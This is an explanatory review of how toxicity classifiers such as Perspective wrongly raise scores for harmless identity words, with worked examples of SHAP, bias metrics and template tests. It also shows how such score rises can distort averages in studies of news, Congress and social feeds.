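A researcher can also take a real text, rather than an artificial one, and calculate how much each word contributed to its score. A common tool is SHAP, which hides different combinations of words and measures how the score changes. Suppose a sentence about a "lazy priest" scores 0.60. It scores 0.30 with "priest" hidden, 0.15 with "lazy" hidden and 0.05 with both hidden. "Priest" adds 0.10 without "lazy" and 0.30 with it, so its contribution is the average, 0.20. "Lazy" adds 0.25 without "priest" and 0.45 with it, so its contribution is 0.35. The two contributions add up to 0.55, the difference between the score of the full sentence and the score with both words hidden.

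Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *NLPGuard*, used such explanations to find out how far classifiers rely on protected attributes, such as race, religion and sex. They ran Detoxify on 153,164 Wikipedia comments, of which it labelled 36,148 toxic, and calculated the contribution of every word in those. A word's overall importance is its average contribution,

*I*(*w*) = sum of the contributions of *w* / number of times *w* occurs

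which lets rare words rank high too. They kept the top 400 words, because removing more than that from the comments made little further difference to the classifier's performance.

SHAP and integrated gradients agreed on 307 of the top 400 words. Integrated gradients moves in small steps from a blank text to the real one and adds up how strongly the score responds to each word along the way. It took about 0.2 seconds per text, while SHAP took about 30 seconds. For all the toxic comments, that is roughly two hours against twelve and a half days. But integrated gradients requires access to the model's internals, which Perspective doesn't offer.

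The next step was to decide which of the 400 words referred to one of the nine characteristics that the UK's Equality Act protects.

| Who or what labelled the words | Protected attributes among the 400 |
|---|---|
| First expert | 72 |
| Second expert | 66 |
| Paid crowd workers | 108 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 93 |
| Fixed list of 51 terms | 9 |

The paper's headline figure, that 23% of the most important words are protected attributes, is based on counts by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older language model. The experts' counts give 17% to 18%. The experts agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level) and less well with the language model (0.67 and 0.56), so the lower figure is probably more accurate. Even by the experts' counts, the fixed list missed most of the relevant words.

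Greco and colleagues then deleted the 93 words from the training data and retrained the classifier. Its new top 400 words included 40 protected attributes. Of these, 21 were among the deleted words and 19 were new, so one round of deletion was not enough. The deleted words may have reappeared because Detoxify is built on BERT, a language model that had already learned from general text which words resemble each other.

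The method explains only texts that the classifier has labelled toxic, so it leaves out a calm sentence whose score rises from 0.05 to 0.35. It may also exaggerate a word's effect in ordinary text. In the example above, "priest" gets a contribution of 0.20 because of the insult next to it, but adds only 0.10 in the milder sentence. The researchers could have explained low-scoring texts as well, but they would still have needed the contributions of ordinary words to judge whether a small rise, such as 0.03, was unusual.

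In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues also ran SHAP on the five commercial services they studied, which often relied on identity words such as "black". The analyses of Perspective and Microsoft's service took two weeks of continuous requests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that SHAP sometimes traced a classifier's false alarms to single words, such as swear words or political jargon.

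### Searching without a preset list

NLPGuard finds important words without a list but then keeps only the protected attributes, so it would drop "sleet" or "Hegel". In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names in film reviews as misleading clues and found parts of the model that pushed it towards a verdict before it had processed the whole review. Their technique traces these early decisions back to the words that caused them, whatever those words are. Like integrated gradients, it needs access to the model's internals.

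*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for patterns rather than single words. A language model read training comments without their labels and proposed surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that checks whether a comment has the pattern. On a public collection of news-site comments, it proposed 1,695 patterns, which automatic checks and merging reduced to 223. Ravuru and Srivastava then used statistical tests to select the patterns linked to toxic labels, repeated the tests on held-out comments, and kept the top ten. Finally, they had a language model rewrite comments to remove each pattern and measured how much the score changed.

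Six of the ten patterns contained identity words, covering six of the collection's eight identity groups. A simpler search that ranked single words by their association with toxic labels found only insults in its top ten. Removing the identity patterns lowered a BERT classifier's toxicity score by 0.43 to 0.52 on average. Frequent use of "you" was also among the ten patterns, and removing it lowered the score by 0.40, which supports Hede and colleagues' suspicion about that word. These drops are probably larger than the effect of each pattern alone, because the rewriting often removed several patterns at once.

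UNMASK missed the groups "male" and "female", although "woman", "men" and "she" are all on Hede and colleagues' lists. It also found a pattern of plain insults such as "idiot", which ought to raise the score. One of its checks counts how often the classifier predicts the toxic label, so a pattern that raised scores only in the low range would probably fail that check.

### Access, cost and low scores

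| Method | Access needed | Cost | Finds rises in the low range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training counts | Labelled training data | No requests | No, only suggests candidates |
| Single words with a 0.5 rule | Scores | 1 request per word | No |
| Five templates with a reference set | Scores | 5 requests per word | Yes |
| SHAP | Scores | Up to 3,000 requests per text in NLPGuard | Only if run on low-scoring texts |
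| Integrated gradients | Inside of the model | About 0.2 seconds per text in NLPGuard | Only if run on low-scoring texts |
| UNMASK | Labelled texts and scores | Many rewritten texts and two language models | Unlikely |

At Perspective's limit of one request per second, SHAP could take 50 minutes to explain a single text. In about the same time, a researcher could score each of Hede and colleagues' 2,671 words individually.

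That scan would miss rises in the low range only because of the 0.5 rule. Its results would include the scores of the 742 reference words, so the researcher could calculate their mean and standard deviation and set a cutoff without sending more requests. Words above the cutoff could then be tested in the templates or in real comments to see whether they also raise the scores of whole sentences. This method could still miss a word that raises scores only when combined with other words, as "priest" partly does next to "lazy".

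## Using human judgement to tell mistaken rises from deserved ones

A word that scores above the baseline may deserve its score. "Scum" and "Muslim" can both raise a toxicity score, but only the rise for "Muslim" is clearly a mistake. A rise is deserved if readers would also find the text more abusive with that word in it, and mistaken otherwise. The scores alone can't settle this, because false and correct associations both raise them.

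Ghosh and colleagues ask separately whether a word itself raises the score and whether it should. The examples below come from their results for India, where "congi" is a slur for supporters of the Congress Party.

| | Should raise the score | Should not raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Raises the score** | scum (deserved rise) | Muslim (mistaken rise) |
| **Does not raise it** | congi (missed insult) | journalist (correctly ignored) |

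A rise for the same word can be mistaken in one sentence and deserved in another. Garg and colleagues point out that a harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic when "white" replaces "black". A rise for "white" is mistaken in "We wrote white on the page" but deserved in a racist slogan.

### Measures based on labelled comments

If people have labelled comments as toxic or harmless, a researcher can check whether harmless comments about a group score higher than other harmless comments. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed five measures for such comparisons in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. None of the measures needs a decision threshold. They call the comments that do not mention the group the "background".

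Three of the measures build on the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that the classifier orders every pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The most relevant version here is the BPSN AUC, short for "background positive, subgroup negative", where positive means toxic:

BPSN AUC = P(a toxic background comment outscores a harmless comment about the group)

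It is low when harmless comments about the group score higher than real abuse elsewhere. The negative average equality gap, or negative AEG, compares only harmless comments:

Negative AEG = 1/2 − P(a harmless background comment outscores a harmless comment about the group)

"Negative" here refers to the harmless comments, not to the sign of the result. The measure runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and is above zero when comments about the group tend to score higher.

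Suppose a classifier gives these scores to twelve comments:

| Comments | Scores |
|---|---|
| Harmless, group not mentioned | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20 |
| Harmless, group mentioned | 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 |
| Toxic, group not mentioned | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.5, every label is correct. Every toxic comment outscores every harmless one, so the BPSN AUC is a perfect 1. But a harmless comment from the first row can be paired with one from the second in 16 ways, and the first-row comment scores higher in only one of them (0.20 against 0.15). The negative AEG is therefore 0.5 − 1/16, or about 0.44, which is close to its maximum. This difference between whole comments is the kind that Hede and colleagues call a sub-error when it occurs in single words.

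The negative AEG measures how consistently one kind of comment outscores the other, but not by how much. It would be 0.5 whether all four comments about the group scored 0.21 or all scored 0.45. The difference between the two averages, which is 0.155 in the example, is a useful addition. Borkan and colleagues say that a small, even shift may not matter in every use.

A positive gap can also be deserved. A comment that one reader in ten finds toxic and a comment that four in ten find toxic both normally count as harmless, but a good classifier should score the second higher. If comments about gay people include more of these borderline cases, part of their higher scores is deserved. Comparing only comments with the same share of toxic ratings would remove most of this effect.

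### Perspective's first and sixth models

Borkan and colleagues used the measures to compare the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained on rebalanced data. They began with 77,000 template sentences, half toxic and half harmless, covering 50 identity terms.

| Word | BPSN AUC, first → sixth | Negative AEG, first → sixth |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 → 0.91 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
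| gay | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.48 → 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 → 0.98 | 0.47 → 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 → 0.99 | 0.41 → 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.35 → 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.28 → 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.26 → 0.32 |

In the first version, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" outscored a toxic background sentence 57% of the time, compared with 9% in the sixth. But the negative AEG hardly changed. A harmless sentence containing "gay" still outscored other harmless sentences about 97% of the time, and for "bisexual", "queer" and "black" the gap became more consistent. The update had mostly corrected the worst errors but left many smaller rises in place, which may be why Hede and colleagues still found so many identity words above their cutoff.

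The comparison on real text used 1.8 million comments from online forums. Raters had marked which identities 450,000 of them mentioned, so a comment about "same-sex marriage" counts even if it contains none of the usual identity words. On comments shorter than 100 characters, the sixth version did better for most groups, but not for comments about Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless text. On comments of all lengths, the two versions performed about the same, probably because Jigsaw had added most of the new text to the short ones.

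### Finding suspect words in 73 million tweets

Most countries have no large collection of labelled comments, so Ghosh and colleagues started with about 73 million unlabelled tweets from 2018 and 2019. The tweets came from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. Many people in these countries write English online, but it often differs from the English that Perspective was probably trained on.

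They used Perspective's scores to divide the tweets into toxic and non-toxic, then looked for words that were over-represented in the toxic ones. The basic measure is the log-odds ratio. If a word makes up *a* of the *A* words in toxic tweets and *b* of the *B* words in the others, it is

log-odds ratio = ln[*a* / (*A* − *a*)] − ln[*b* / (*B* − *b*)]

A word that occurs 40 times among 10,000 words of toxic tweets and 50 times among 100,000 words of other tweets has a log-odds ratio of about 2.1, so its odds are eight times as high in the toxic tweets. A word that occurs 4 and 5 times in the same two sets has the same ratio, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Dividing the ratio by its standard error, roughly the square root of 1/*a* + 1/*b*, where *a* and *b* are the word's two counts, gives about 9.8 for the common word and 3.1 for the rare one. Ghosh and colleagues used a refined version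 that also accounts for each word's expected frequency, so that very rare and very common words do not distort the list.

Common swear words would top such a list in any country. To remove them, the researchers kept only words that were also unusually frequent in one country's toxic tweets compared with toxic tweets from all seven countries. Jamaica had the fewest words left, with 260, and India had the most, with 666. Pakistan's list included "muslims" and "journalism".

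This selection can miss slurs because Perspective's scores determined which tweets counted as toxic. If Perspective doesn't score a slur as toxic, the slur can get onto the list only when people often use it alongside words that Perspective does score as toxic.

### Four kinds of response curve

Next, the researchers took the nouns and names on the list, 77% of the total, and substituted each one for the word "person" in 33 templates. They recorded the new scores, as in perturbation sensitivity analysis, but looked at how the shift in score changed from mild templates to hostile ones instead of averaging the shifts.

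| Template | Score with "person" |
|---|---|
| The person is there | 0.050 |
| You are a person | 0.107 |
| These people don't make any sense | 0.243 |
| I really dislike person | 0.445 |
| A person disgusts me | 0.550 |
| I hate person | 0.762 |
| Person sucks | 0.887 |

Each word then had 33 scores, which form a curve when plotted against the original template scores. The team grouped the curves using k-means, an algorithm that clusters similar sets of numbers. They tried three to six clusters and chose four after inspecting the results.

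| Curve | Effect on the templates | Words from India |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the middle | Templates with middling scores rise most | Muslim, Hindu, Christian, women, feminist |
| Uniform jump | Even mild templates get very high scores | morons, fools, scum, pervert |
| Weak rise | Mild templates rise somewhat, hostile ones hardly change | terrorist, killer, donkey, presstitute |
| No change | Scores stay close to those for "person" | journalist, child, country, congi |

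Ghosh and colleagues interpret the rise in the middle as an unwanted bias and the uniform jump as correct recognition of an insult. They think the weak rise means Perspective has only partly learned that a word is offensive. A word that doesn't change the score may be harmless or may be an insult that Perspective has never learned. The sentence "___, let it go!" scored 0.10 with one Hindi insult in the blank and 0.97 with its English equivalent.

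The rise for templates with middling scores is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because these templates are themselves hostile. "I really dislike ___" or "A ___ disgusts me" becomes bigotry when the word is "Muslim". Readers would probably find that worse than disliking an unspecified person, so some of the rise is deserved. Only the ten mild templates, which score between 0.05 and 0.12 with "person", show a clearly mistaken rise for words like "Muslim".

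The S-shaped scoring curve common in classifiers may also contribute, since it enlarges rises in the middle whether or not a word's association with abuse is sound. In other countries, the clusters that rise in the middle include both kinds of word, such as "skank" and "asians" in the Philippines and "gringo" and "jewish" in Mexico. The shape of a curve therefore shows how strongly a classifier associates a word with abuse, but people still have to judge whether the association is right.

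### What local raters thought of the words

Ghosh and colleagues hired 25 raters per country through the survey company Qualtrics. Each rater sorted 60 words into "inoffensive", "sometimes offensive", "highly offensive" and "don't know this word". Ten were control words, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who got more than three of them wrong. Before those exclusions, each of the 250 words per country had five ratings. The team could not recruit raters in Jamaica, so the study covers six of the seven countries.

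The researchers expected raters to find the words that rise in the middle about as inoffensive as the words that change nothing, the weak-rise words more offensive, and the uniform-jump words the most offensive. The ratings largely followed this pattern. In India, ratings for the first two clusters did not differ by a statistically significant amount, which suggests that Perspective's higher scores for words such as "Muslim" and "Hindu" did not reflect local opinion.

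The no-change cluster is a poor benchmark for harmless words, though, because it includes unrecognised insults such as "congi". If these insults raised the cluster's average rating for offensiveness, the words that rise in the middle could match that average and still be somewhat offensive. Asking the same raters about a few dozen ordinary words would have given a cleaner comparison, much as a reference set does for a classifier's scores.

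Nigeria was an exception to the pattern, because raters there found the words that rise in the middle more offensive than the no-change words and slightly more offensive than the weak-rise words. The cluster includes "feminist", "junkie", "africans" and "maggot". Ghosh and colleagues consider these words only slightly negative and conclude that local readers can differ from outsiders. That may be so, but "junkie" and "maggot" are insults in American English too, and the cluster's average does not show whether the Nigerian raters also objected to "feminist" or "africans".

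Nigerian data also show that the no-change cluster can include words used as insults, such as "ashawo", which means prostitute. In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) had Nigerian annotators label tweets. The annotators labelled one tweet, which dismisses somebody as "this ashawo woman", hateful towards women. On a random sample of about 30,000 Nigerian tweets, of which 0.16% were hateful, Perspective had an average precision of 4.3%. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks hateful tweets above the others, and a perfect score is 100%. A model that the team trained on Nigerian tweets reached 34%.

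Unrecognised slurs are a problem in American English as well. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) compared hateful template sentences containing slurs with the same sentences using the groups' ordinary names. On average, Perspective gave the sentences with slurs lower toxicity scores, especially when the slurs were antisemitic. A scan for high-scoring words could therefore report "Jew" and miss a slur for Jews.

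### Attempts to remove the bias

Perspective's training data are not public, so Ghosh and colleagues trained their own classifier on Jigsaw's public collection of news-site comments and tested remedies on it. They used this classifier's scores to search for suspect words and found 150 candidates. They studied the 120 that appeared in at least ten toxic and ten harmless comments.

They tried three remedies. Deletion removes every training comment that contains a suspect word. Substitution keeps the comments but replaces the word with a marker for an unknown word. Balancing trains the finished classifier further on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for each word.

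| Remedy | Average BPSN AUC | Average negative AEG | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Deletion | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Substitution | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Balancing | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.69 |

F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. Deletion and substitution lowered F1 considerably and made both bias measures slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the language model underneath the classifier already contained the associations. Both remedies also remove harmless examples from which the classifier could have learned that a word isn't toxic.

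The remedies' effects differed between the clusters, which the averages do not show. For the uniform-jump words, which are mostly real insults, all three remedies raised the BPSN AUC from 0.71 to 0.81 or 0.82. For the words that rise in the middle, deletion and substitution lowered it from 0.90 to 0.86, and balancing raised it by only 0.01. So the remedies helped most with harmless comments that contain an insult, such as quotations or jokes between friends, and did little for the names of religions and nationalities.

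Lowering a word's score can also remove a rise that was deserved. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested Google's moderation model ShieldGemma on posts containing slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. When they added a sentence to the model's instructions saying that reclaimed language is allowed, its scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model flagged fewer harmless posts but was no better at telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones.

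### What a reference set misses

The five news templates are all mild, since ordinary words average 0.09 in them. They show only the start of a response curve, where the words that rise in the middle and the weak-rise words look much alike. The following scores are invented:

| Curve | Template at 0.08 | Template at 0.45 | Template at 0.80 | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the middle | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
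| Weak rise | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Uniform jump | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| No change | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0 |

In the mild template, the first two words both score 0.20, so the reference-set method would flag both without distinguishing between them. Averaging over all three templates separates them, but a word that added 0.15 to every template would have the same average as the first word. Comparing each word with the reference words template by template distinguishes such words, and it does not require a single neutral word such as "person".

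The additional templates should have mid-range toxicity scores without attacking whatever fills the slot. In "My damn car broke down, so a ___ drove me home", the swearing is about the car, so a higher score when "Muslim" fills the slot would be a mistake. This is much less certain for "I really dislike ___", because the dislike is directed at whatever fills the slot.

No template can fix the problem in the last row of the table. If a classifier doesn't recognize a slur, it scores the slur like an ordinary word in every template, and the slur could even end up in the reference set. Finding these slurs requires asking people about words with normal scores as well as high ones.

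### Who should decide that a word is harmless

The two researchers who labelled the news words knew American news, which helped, but two people from one university have limited knowledge of what offends others. Their list of non-offensive words includes "Hymie", a slur for Jews, so the method counts a rise that most readers would call deserved as a mistake. It also includes "queer", which some speakers use as an insult and others use with pride to describe themselves.

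Local raters are more likely to know local insults, but they also disagree with each other. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found a set of English comments. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement within each of eight world regions was only 0.09 to 0.14, barely higher than between regions. Agreement was low partly because the researchers had picked many comments that earlier raters had disagreed about. The regions differed most on comments that mention social groups, which are also the comments where it matters most to judge whether a rise is mistaken.

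People who belong to the group in question don't necessarily agree either. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had Black, LGBTQIA+ and female raters judge 300 posts containing slurs that their own communities have reclaimed. Their agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, depending on the slur. Their answers also changed with the assumed author. For posts with the n-word, Perspective's identity-attack score differed by an average of 0.14 from the share of raters who would report the post if an outsider had written it, and by an average of 0.42 from the share who would report it if the author was Black. A classifier given only the text cannot match both sets of answers, so such a word has no single deserved score.

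Labelled comments have the same problem. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three groups of American raters judge 25,500 news comments: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control group who were neither. For about 12% of the comments, the African American or LGBTQ group's average rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Some of these gaps must be due to chance, because each average came from only five ratings. But 71% of the comments with a large gap mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those with no gap. A negative AEG might therefore change if it were calculated from another group's labels.

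Detailed guidelines can increase agreement between annotators because they settle many doubtful cases in advance, though this means that whoever writes them makes much of the decision. Tonneau and colleagues' annotators followed extensive written guidelines and reached an agreement of 0.7. Their task was different, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Ratings from local people are still worth collecting, and they are cheap. At Ghosh and colleagues' rate of 50 words per person, five ratings for each of the 2,671 news words would take about 267 raters. The researchers paid each rater between $6.50 and $12.50, so total pay would be roughly $1,700 to $3,300. Rating the whole list would also identify some slurs that the classifier fails to detect.

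Five ratings are too few to judge a disputed word reliably. If 30% of a population finds a word offensive, a majority of five randomly chosen people will call it offensive about 16% of the time. Publishing the share of raters who object to each word, next to its template score, would let readers distinguish "sleet" from "queer" even if a majority vote put both in the same category.

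## What raised low scores do to averages and filters

If a comment's toxicity score rises from 0.05 to 0.35, its label stays the same at the usual threshold, so a moderator may never notice. But many researchers average the raw scores to compare sources or periods, and some count or discard every text that scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. In both cases, a small mistaken rise can change the result.

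### Three news programmes, rated by people and by Perspective

Hede and colleagues checked whether Perspective ranks the three news programmes as people do. A student assistant read each transcript and marked speaker turns that seemed notably uncivil or civil. The team took snippets of about 200 words around marked turns and added some random ones, for a total of 219. Two other assistants, who didn't know why each snippet had been chosen, rated the snippets from 1 to 10 on four scales: polite to rude, friendly to hostile, cooperative to quarrelsome, and calm to agitated. A snippet's incivility score is the average of these ratings. The raters agreed well, with pairwise correlations between 0.65 and 0.86.

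| Measure | Fox | MSNBC | PBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | 116 | 44 | 59 |
| Snippets taken around an uncivil turn | 81 | 13 | 11 |
| Average human rating (10 = most uncivil) | 7.09 | 4.97 | 3.87 |
| Average Perspective score | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Uncivil turns per transcript, marked by a person | 4.53 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| Turns per transcript that Perspective scored 0.5 or higher | 6.18 | 0.29 | 1.41 |

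The averages don't describe the programmes' typical tone, because 70% of the Fox snippets came from around an uncivil turn, compared with 30% for MSNBC and 19% for PBS. But people and Perspective judged the same snippets, so their rankings can be compared. Both rated Fox by far the worst. People rated MSNBC one point less civil than PBS, but Perspective gave PBS a slightly higher toxicity score.

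Hede and colleagues call the difference between Perspective's scores for PBS and MSNBC statistically significant, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.14 to 0.19 for PBS and 0.12 to 0.17 for MSNBC). Judging by those intervals, the gap of 0.02 is about 1.1 standard errors. The team may have used a test that compares ranks instead of averages, as it did for the human ratings. The safer conclusion is that Perspective failed to detect a difference that people noticed, rather than that it reliably reversed it.

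The correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores was 0.51 for snippets and 0.29 for transcripts. Part of the 0.51 probably reflects the large gap between Fox and the other two programmes. Perspective's scores hardly changed with the human rating when that rating was below 6, and the average human ratings for MSNBC and PBS are in that range.

Sarcasm is one reason for the wrong order. In one MSNBC snippet, the speaker jokes that the president will soon announce that he invented baseball and rap music. People rated it 7.63, and Perspective gave it 0.10. Two other sarcastic snippets, rated 7.50 and 7.75, scored 0.12 and 0.15. If just these three had scored 0.50, MSNBC's average would have risen from 0.15 to about 0.18, which is above the PBS average, so missed sarcasm alone could explain the wrong order.

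Raised scores could have the same effect by making PBS look less civil than it is. But some of the PBS errors come from words that really are rude, so a list of harmless trigger words can't account for them. A teacher calls the idea of arming teachers the "stupidest thing" she has ever heard, and a guest describes how life "sucks" after a disaster, but neither is being uncivil to anyone in the conversation.

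Snippet length may also have mattered. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Talas and Hutchings that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. The snippets averaged 207 words, probably about 1,100 characters. If the limit already applied when the team ran its test, Perspective scored less than half of what the raters read and could have missed an insult near the end.

### Whether the trigger words explain the order

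Hede and colleagues counted the segments of each programme that contained at least one trigger word, to link these words to the ranking. The percentages show how each row's segments divide between the programmes.

| Segments containing at least one | Fox | MSNBC | PBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error trigger | 197 (44%) | 55 (12%) | 196 (44%) |
| Sub-error trigger | 1,537 (39%) | 723 (18%) | 1,708 (43%) |
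| Offensive word | 277 (52%) | 101 (19%) | 156 (29%) |

PBS has more than twice as many segments with sub-error triggers as MSNBC, and the paper concludes that this explains why PBS scored higher. But these are counts, and the paper doesn't give the total number of segments for each programme. A programme with more segments will have more of every kind. If PBS had 3,400 segments and MSNBC had 1,300, for example, sub-error triggers would occur in 50% of the PBS segments and 56% of the MSNBC ones. Maddow is known for long monologues, so her programme may well have had fewer, longer segments.

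The number of segments with sub-error triggers, which include words as common as "you" and "people", can be used to correct roughly for the amount of talk. For every 100 of these segments, PBS had 11 segments with an error trigger and MSNBC had 8. This supports the paper's explanation for error triggers, but it can't show whether PBS also used sub-error triggers more often. By the same measure, Fox had 18 segments with offensive words, MSNBC had 14 and PBS had 9, which matches the order of the human ratings. The correction is crude because a long segment is more likely to contain any given kind of word.

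Error triggers also rarely caused errors in real speech. Perspective scored an average of 1.41 turns per PBS transcript at 0.5 or higher, or about 24 turns across 17 transcripts. The segments in the table are probably speaker turns. If so, 196 PBS turns contained an error trigger, and at most 12% of them reached 0.5. A word that causes a wrong label in a four-to-eight-word template often has much less effect in a longer passage.

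Hede and colleagues expected that sentences with several sub-error triggers would often reach the threshold, but they did not test this. At least 1,708 PBS turns contained one or more of these triggers, and at most 24 of those turns, or 1.4%, reached 0.5. Many of the turns probably contained several triggers, since the list includes very common words. The expectation may hold for short sentences with many triggers, but it seems wrong for most of what people say on the news.

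A direct test would change the words and score the snippets again:

1. Replace every non-offensive trigger in the 219 snippets with a reference word of the same grammatical type, and rescore them.
2. As a control, replace the same number of randomly chosen ordinary words instead. Swapping words can make a text clumsy, which might affect the score too.
3. Compare how far each programme's average falls, beyond any change in the control versions.

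If the average fell from 0.17 to 0.12 for PBS and from 0.15 to 0.13 for MSNBC, the trigger words would account for the wrong order. If the averages fell to 0.14 and 0.12 instead, the words would have raised both programmes' scores equally and would not explain their order. Rewriting the sarcastic snippets as plain insults in a separate version would show how much the missed sarcasm contributed.

With 20 control versions of each snippet, the experiment would need 4,818 requests, which would take about 80 minutes at one per second. The snippets and ratings are public, although Perspective has changed since the original study.

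### How small rises add up in an average

If a text contains *n* trigger words on average, and each raises its score by *δ*, the average score of the source rises by about

shift in the average = *n* × *δ*

This assumes that the rises add together, which is only roughly true. For two sources, the false part of the difference is *δ* times the difference in *n*.

Two hypothetical comment sections are equally civil, and both would have an average toxicity score of 0.10 without trigger words. A trigger word that raises the comment's score by 0.03 appears in 60% of the comments in one section and 20% in the other.

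| | First section | Second section |
|---|---|---|
| Average without the rise | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Comments with a trigger word | 60% | 20% |
| Average with the rise | 0.118 | 0.106 |

The first section now appears 0.012 less civil. With a threshold of 0.5, only comments that would otherwise score between 0.47 and 0.50 could change their label, so the proportion labelled toxic would stay almost the same.

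Collecting more comments only makes the false difference look more certain. Random errors cancel out in a large sample, but these rises all go in the same direction. Suppose the scores in each section have a standard deviation of 0.10. With 100 comments from each section, the false difference is less than one standard error and would probably pass as noise. With 1,000 from each, it is about 2.7 standard errors, and a researcher would report it as significant.

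By the same arithmetic, if each trigger word raised a snippet's score by 0.03, PBS snippets would have to contain two more triggers than MSNBC's for every three snippets to produce the gap of 0.02 between them. That is quite possible in passages of 200 words. If each trigger raised the score by only 0.005, because the other words dilute its effect, PBS would have to have four more in every snippet. That is harder to believe, since MSNBC also covers American politics.

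### Incivility in Congress

Political scientists have used average scores for much larger claims. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) scored all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009 and found that incivility rose by 23% over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues list it among studies that used Perspective as a measuring tool.

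Some of this rise could reflect a change in vocabulary. "Trump" is a sub-error trigger, and members of Congress had far more reason to write it in 2019 than in 2009. If the average score rose from 0.10 to 0.123 and each trigger word adds 0.03, it would take 77 extra trigger words per 100 tweets to produce the whole rise, which seems too many. An extra 25 per 100 tweets would produce about a third of it. The real share is unknown, but a researcher could estimate it by rescoring a sample of tweets from each year with the trigger words replaced.

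The scores may not measure political incivility in the first place. *Incivility or Invalidity?* (Gervais, Dye and Chin, 2025) compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgements of incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that F1 never exceeded 0.33 at any decision threshold tested. A classifier would get that result if, for example, it found half of the uncivil tweets and three out of four tweets it flagged were civil.

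An F1 of 0.33 is poor, but averages could still be useful. F1 tends to be low when the target class is rare, even if a classifier ranks texts fairly well. It also does not distinguish errors that cancel out in an average from those that don't. Someone comparing two parties needs to know whether the errors are similar for both, which a single F1 for all tweets can't show.

Researchers still use the raw scores. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) measures toxicity in Facebook comments with Perspective's continuous score. Motte's study of all tweets by members of Congress from June 2017 to December 2022 also uses the continuous score as its main measure. It adds a second measure, in which a language model applies a definition of toxicity that explicitly excludes respectful criticism. A second measure is a useful check if it doesn't have the same errors. If a party's average rises on Perspective's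 score but not on the second measure, vocabulary is one likely reason.

### Counting posts above 0.2

When the cutoff for toxicity is low, a small rise in score can change a post's label. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) studied an Indian video and image platform that replaced the personalised feeds of about two million users with randomly chosen posts. The analysis covers 231,814 active users who read Hindi, and it counts a post as toxic if Perspective gives its text a score above 0.2. By this measure, users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts.

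Kalra chose a low cutoff of 0.2 because toxic posts are rare and a higher cutoff would miss more of them. On a random set of posts labelled by Hindi-reading students, 0.2 gave a better F1 than 0.1. This supports 0.2 as a practical choice for the collection as a whole, but it could still work badly for posts about a particular religion.

| Cutoff | Viewed posts counted as toxic, personalised feeds | Change with random feeds |
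|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4% | −0.6 percentage points |
| 0.3 | 3.0% | −0.14 percentage points |
| 0.4 | 0.3% | +0.03 percentage points |

About 96% of the views counted as toxic were of posts that scored 0.4 or less, so a study with the usual threshold of 0.5 would have counted almost none of them. Kalra describes the results as consistent across cutoffs, which is true of 0.2 and 0.3, but at 0.4 the effect on the toxic share of views changes direction. Users with random feeds viewed 14% fewer posts overall, so they probably still saw slightly fewer posts above 0.4, although these made up a larger share of their views.

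Personalised feeds may favour mildly hostile posts over extreme ones, or many posts scoring between 0.2 and 0.4 may be harmless but contain words that raise the score. Random feeds changed the mix of topics that people saw, and a topic whose usual words raise scores will appear toxic even when nobody is hostile. "Islam" is one of Hede and colleagues' error triggers in English, and Kalra found that "Ram", "Islam" and "Allah" were common in both toxic and non-toxic posts. It is unknown whether the Hindi forms of these words raise scores, but a Hindi reference set could show this. The question is especially important here because the study is about hostility towards Muslims.

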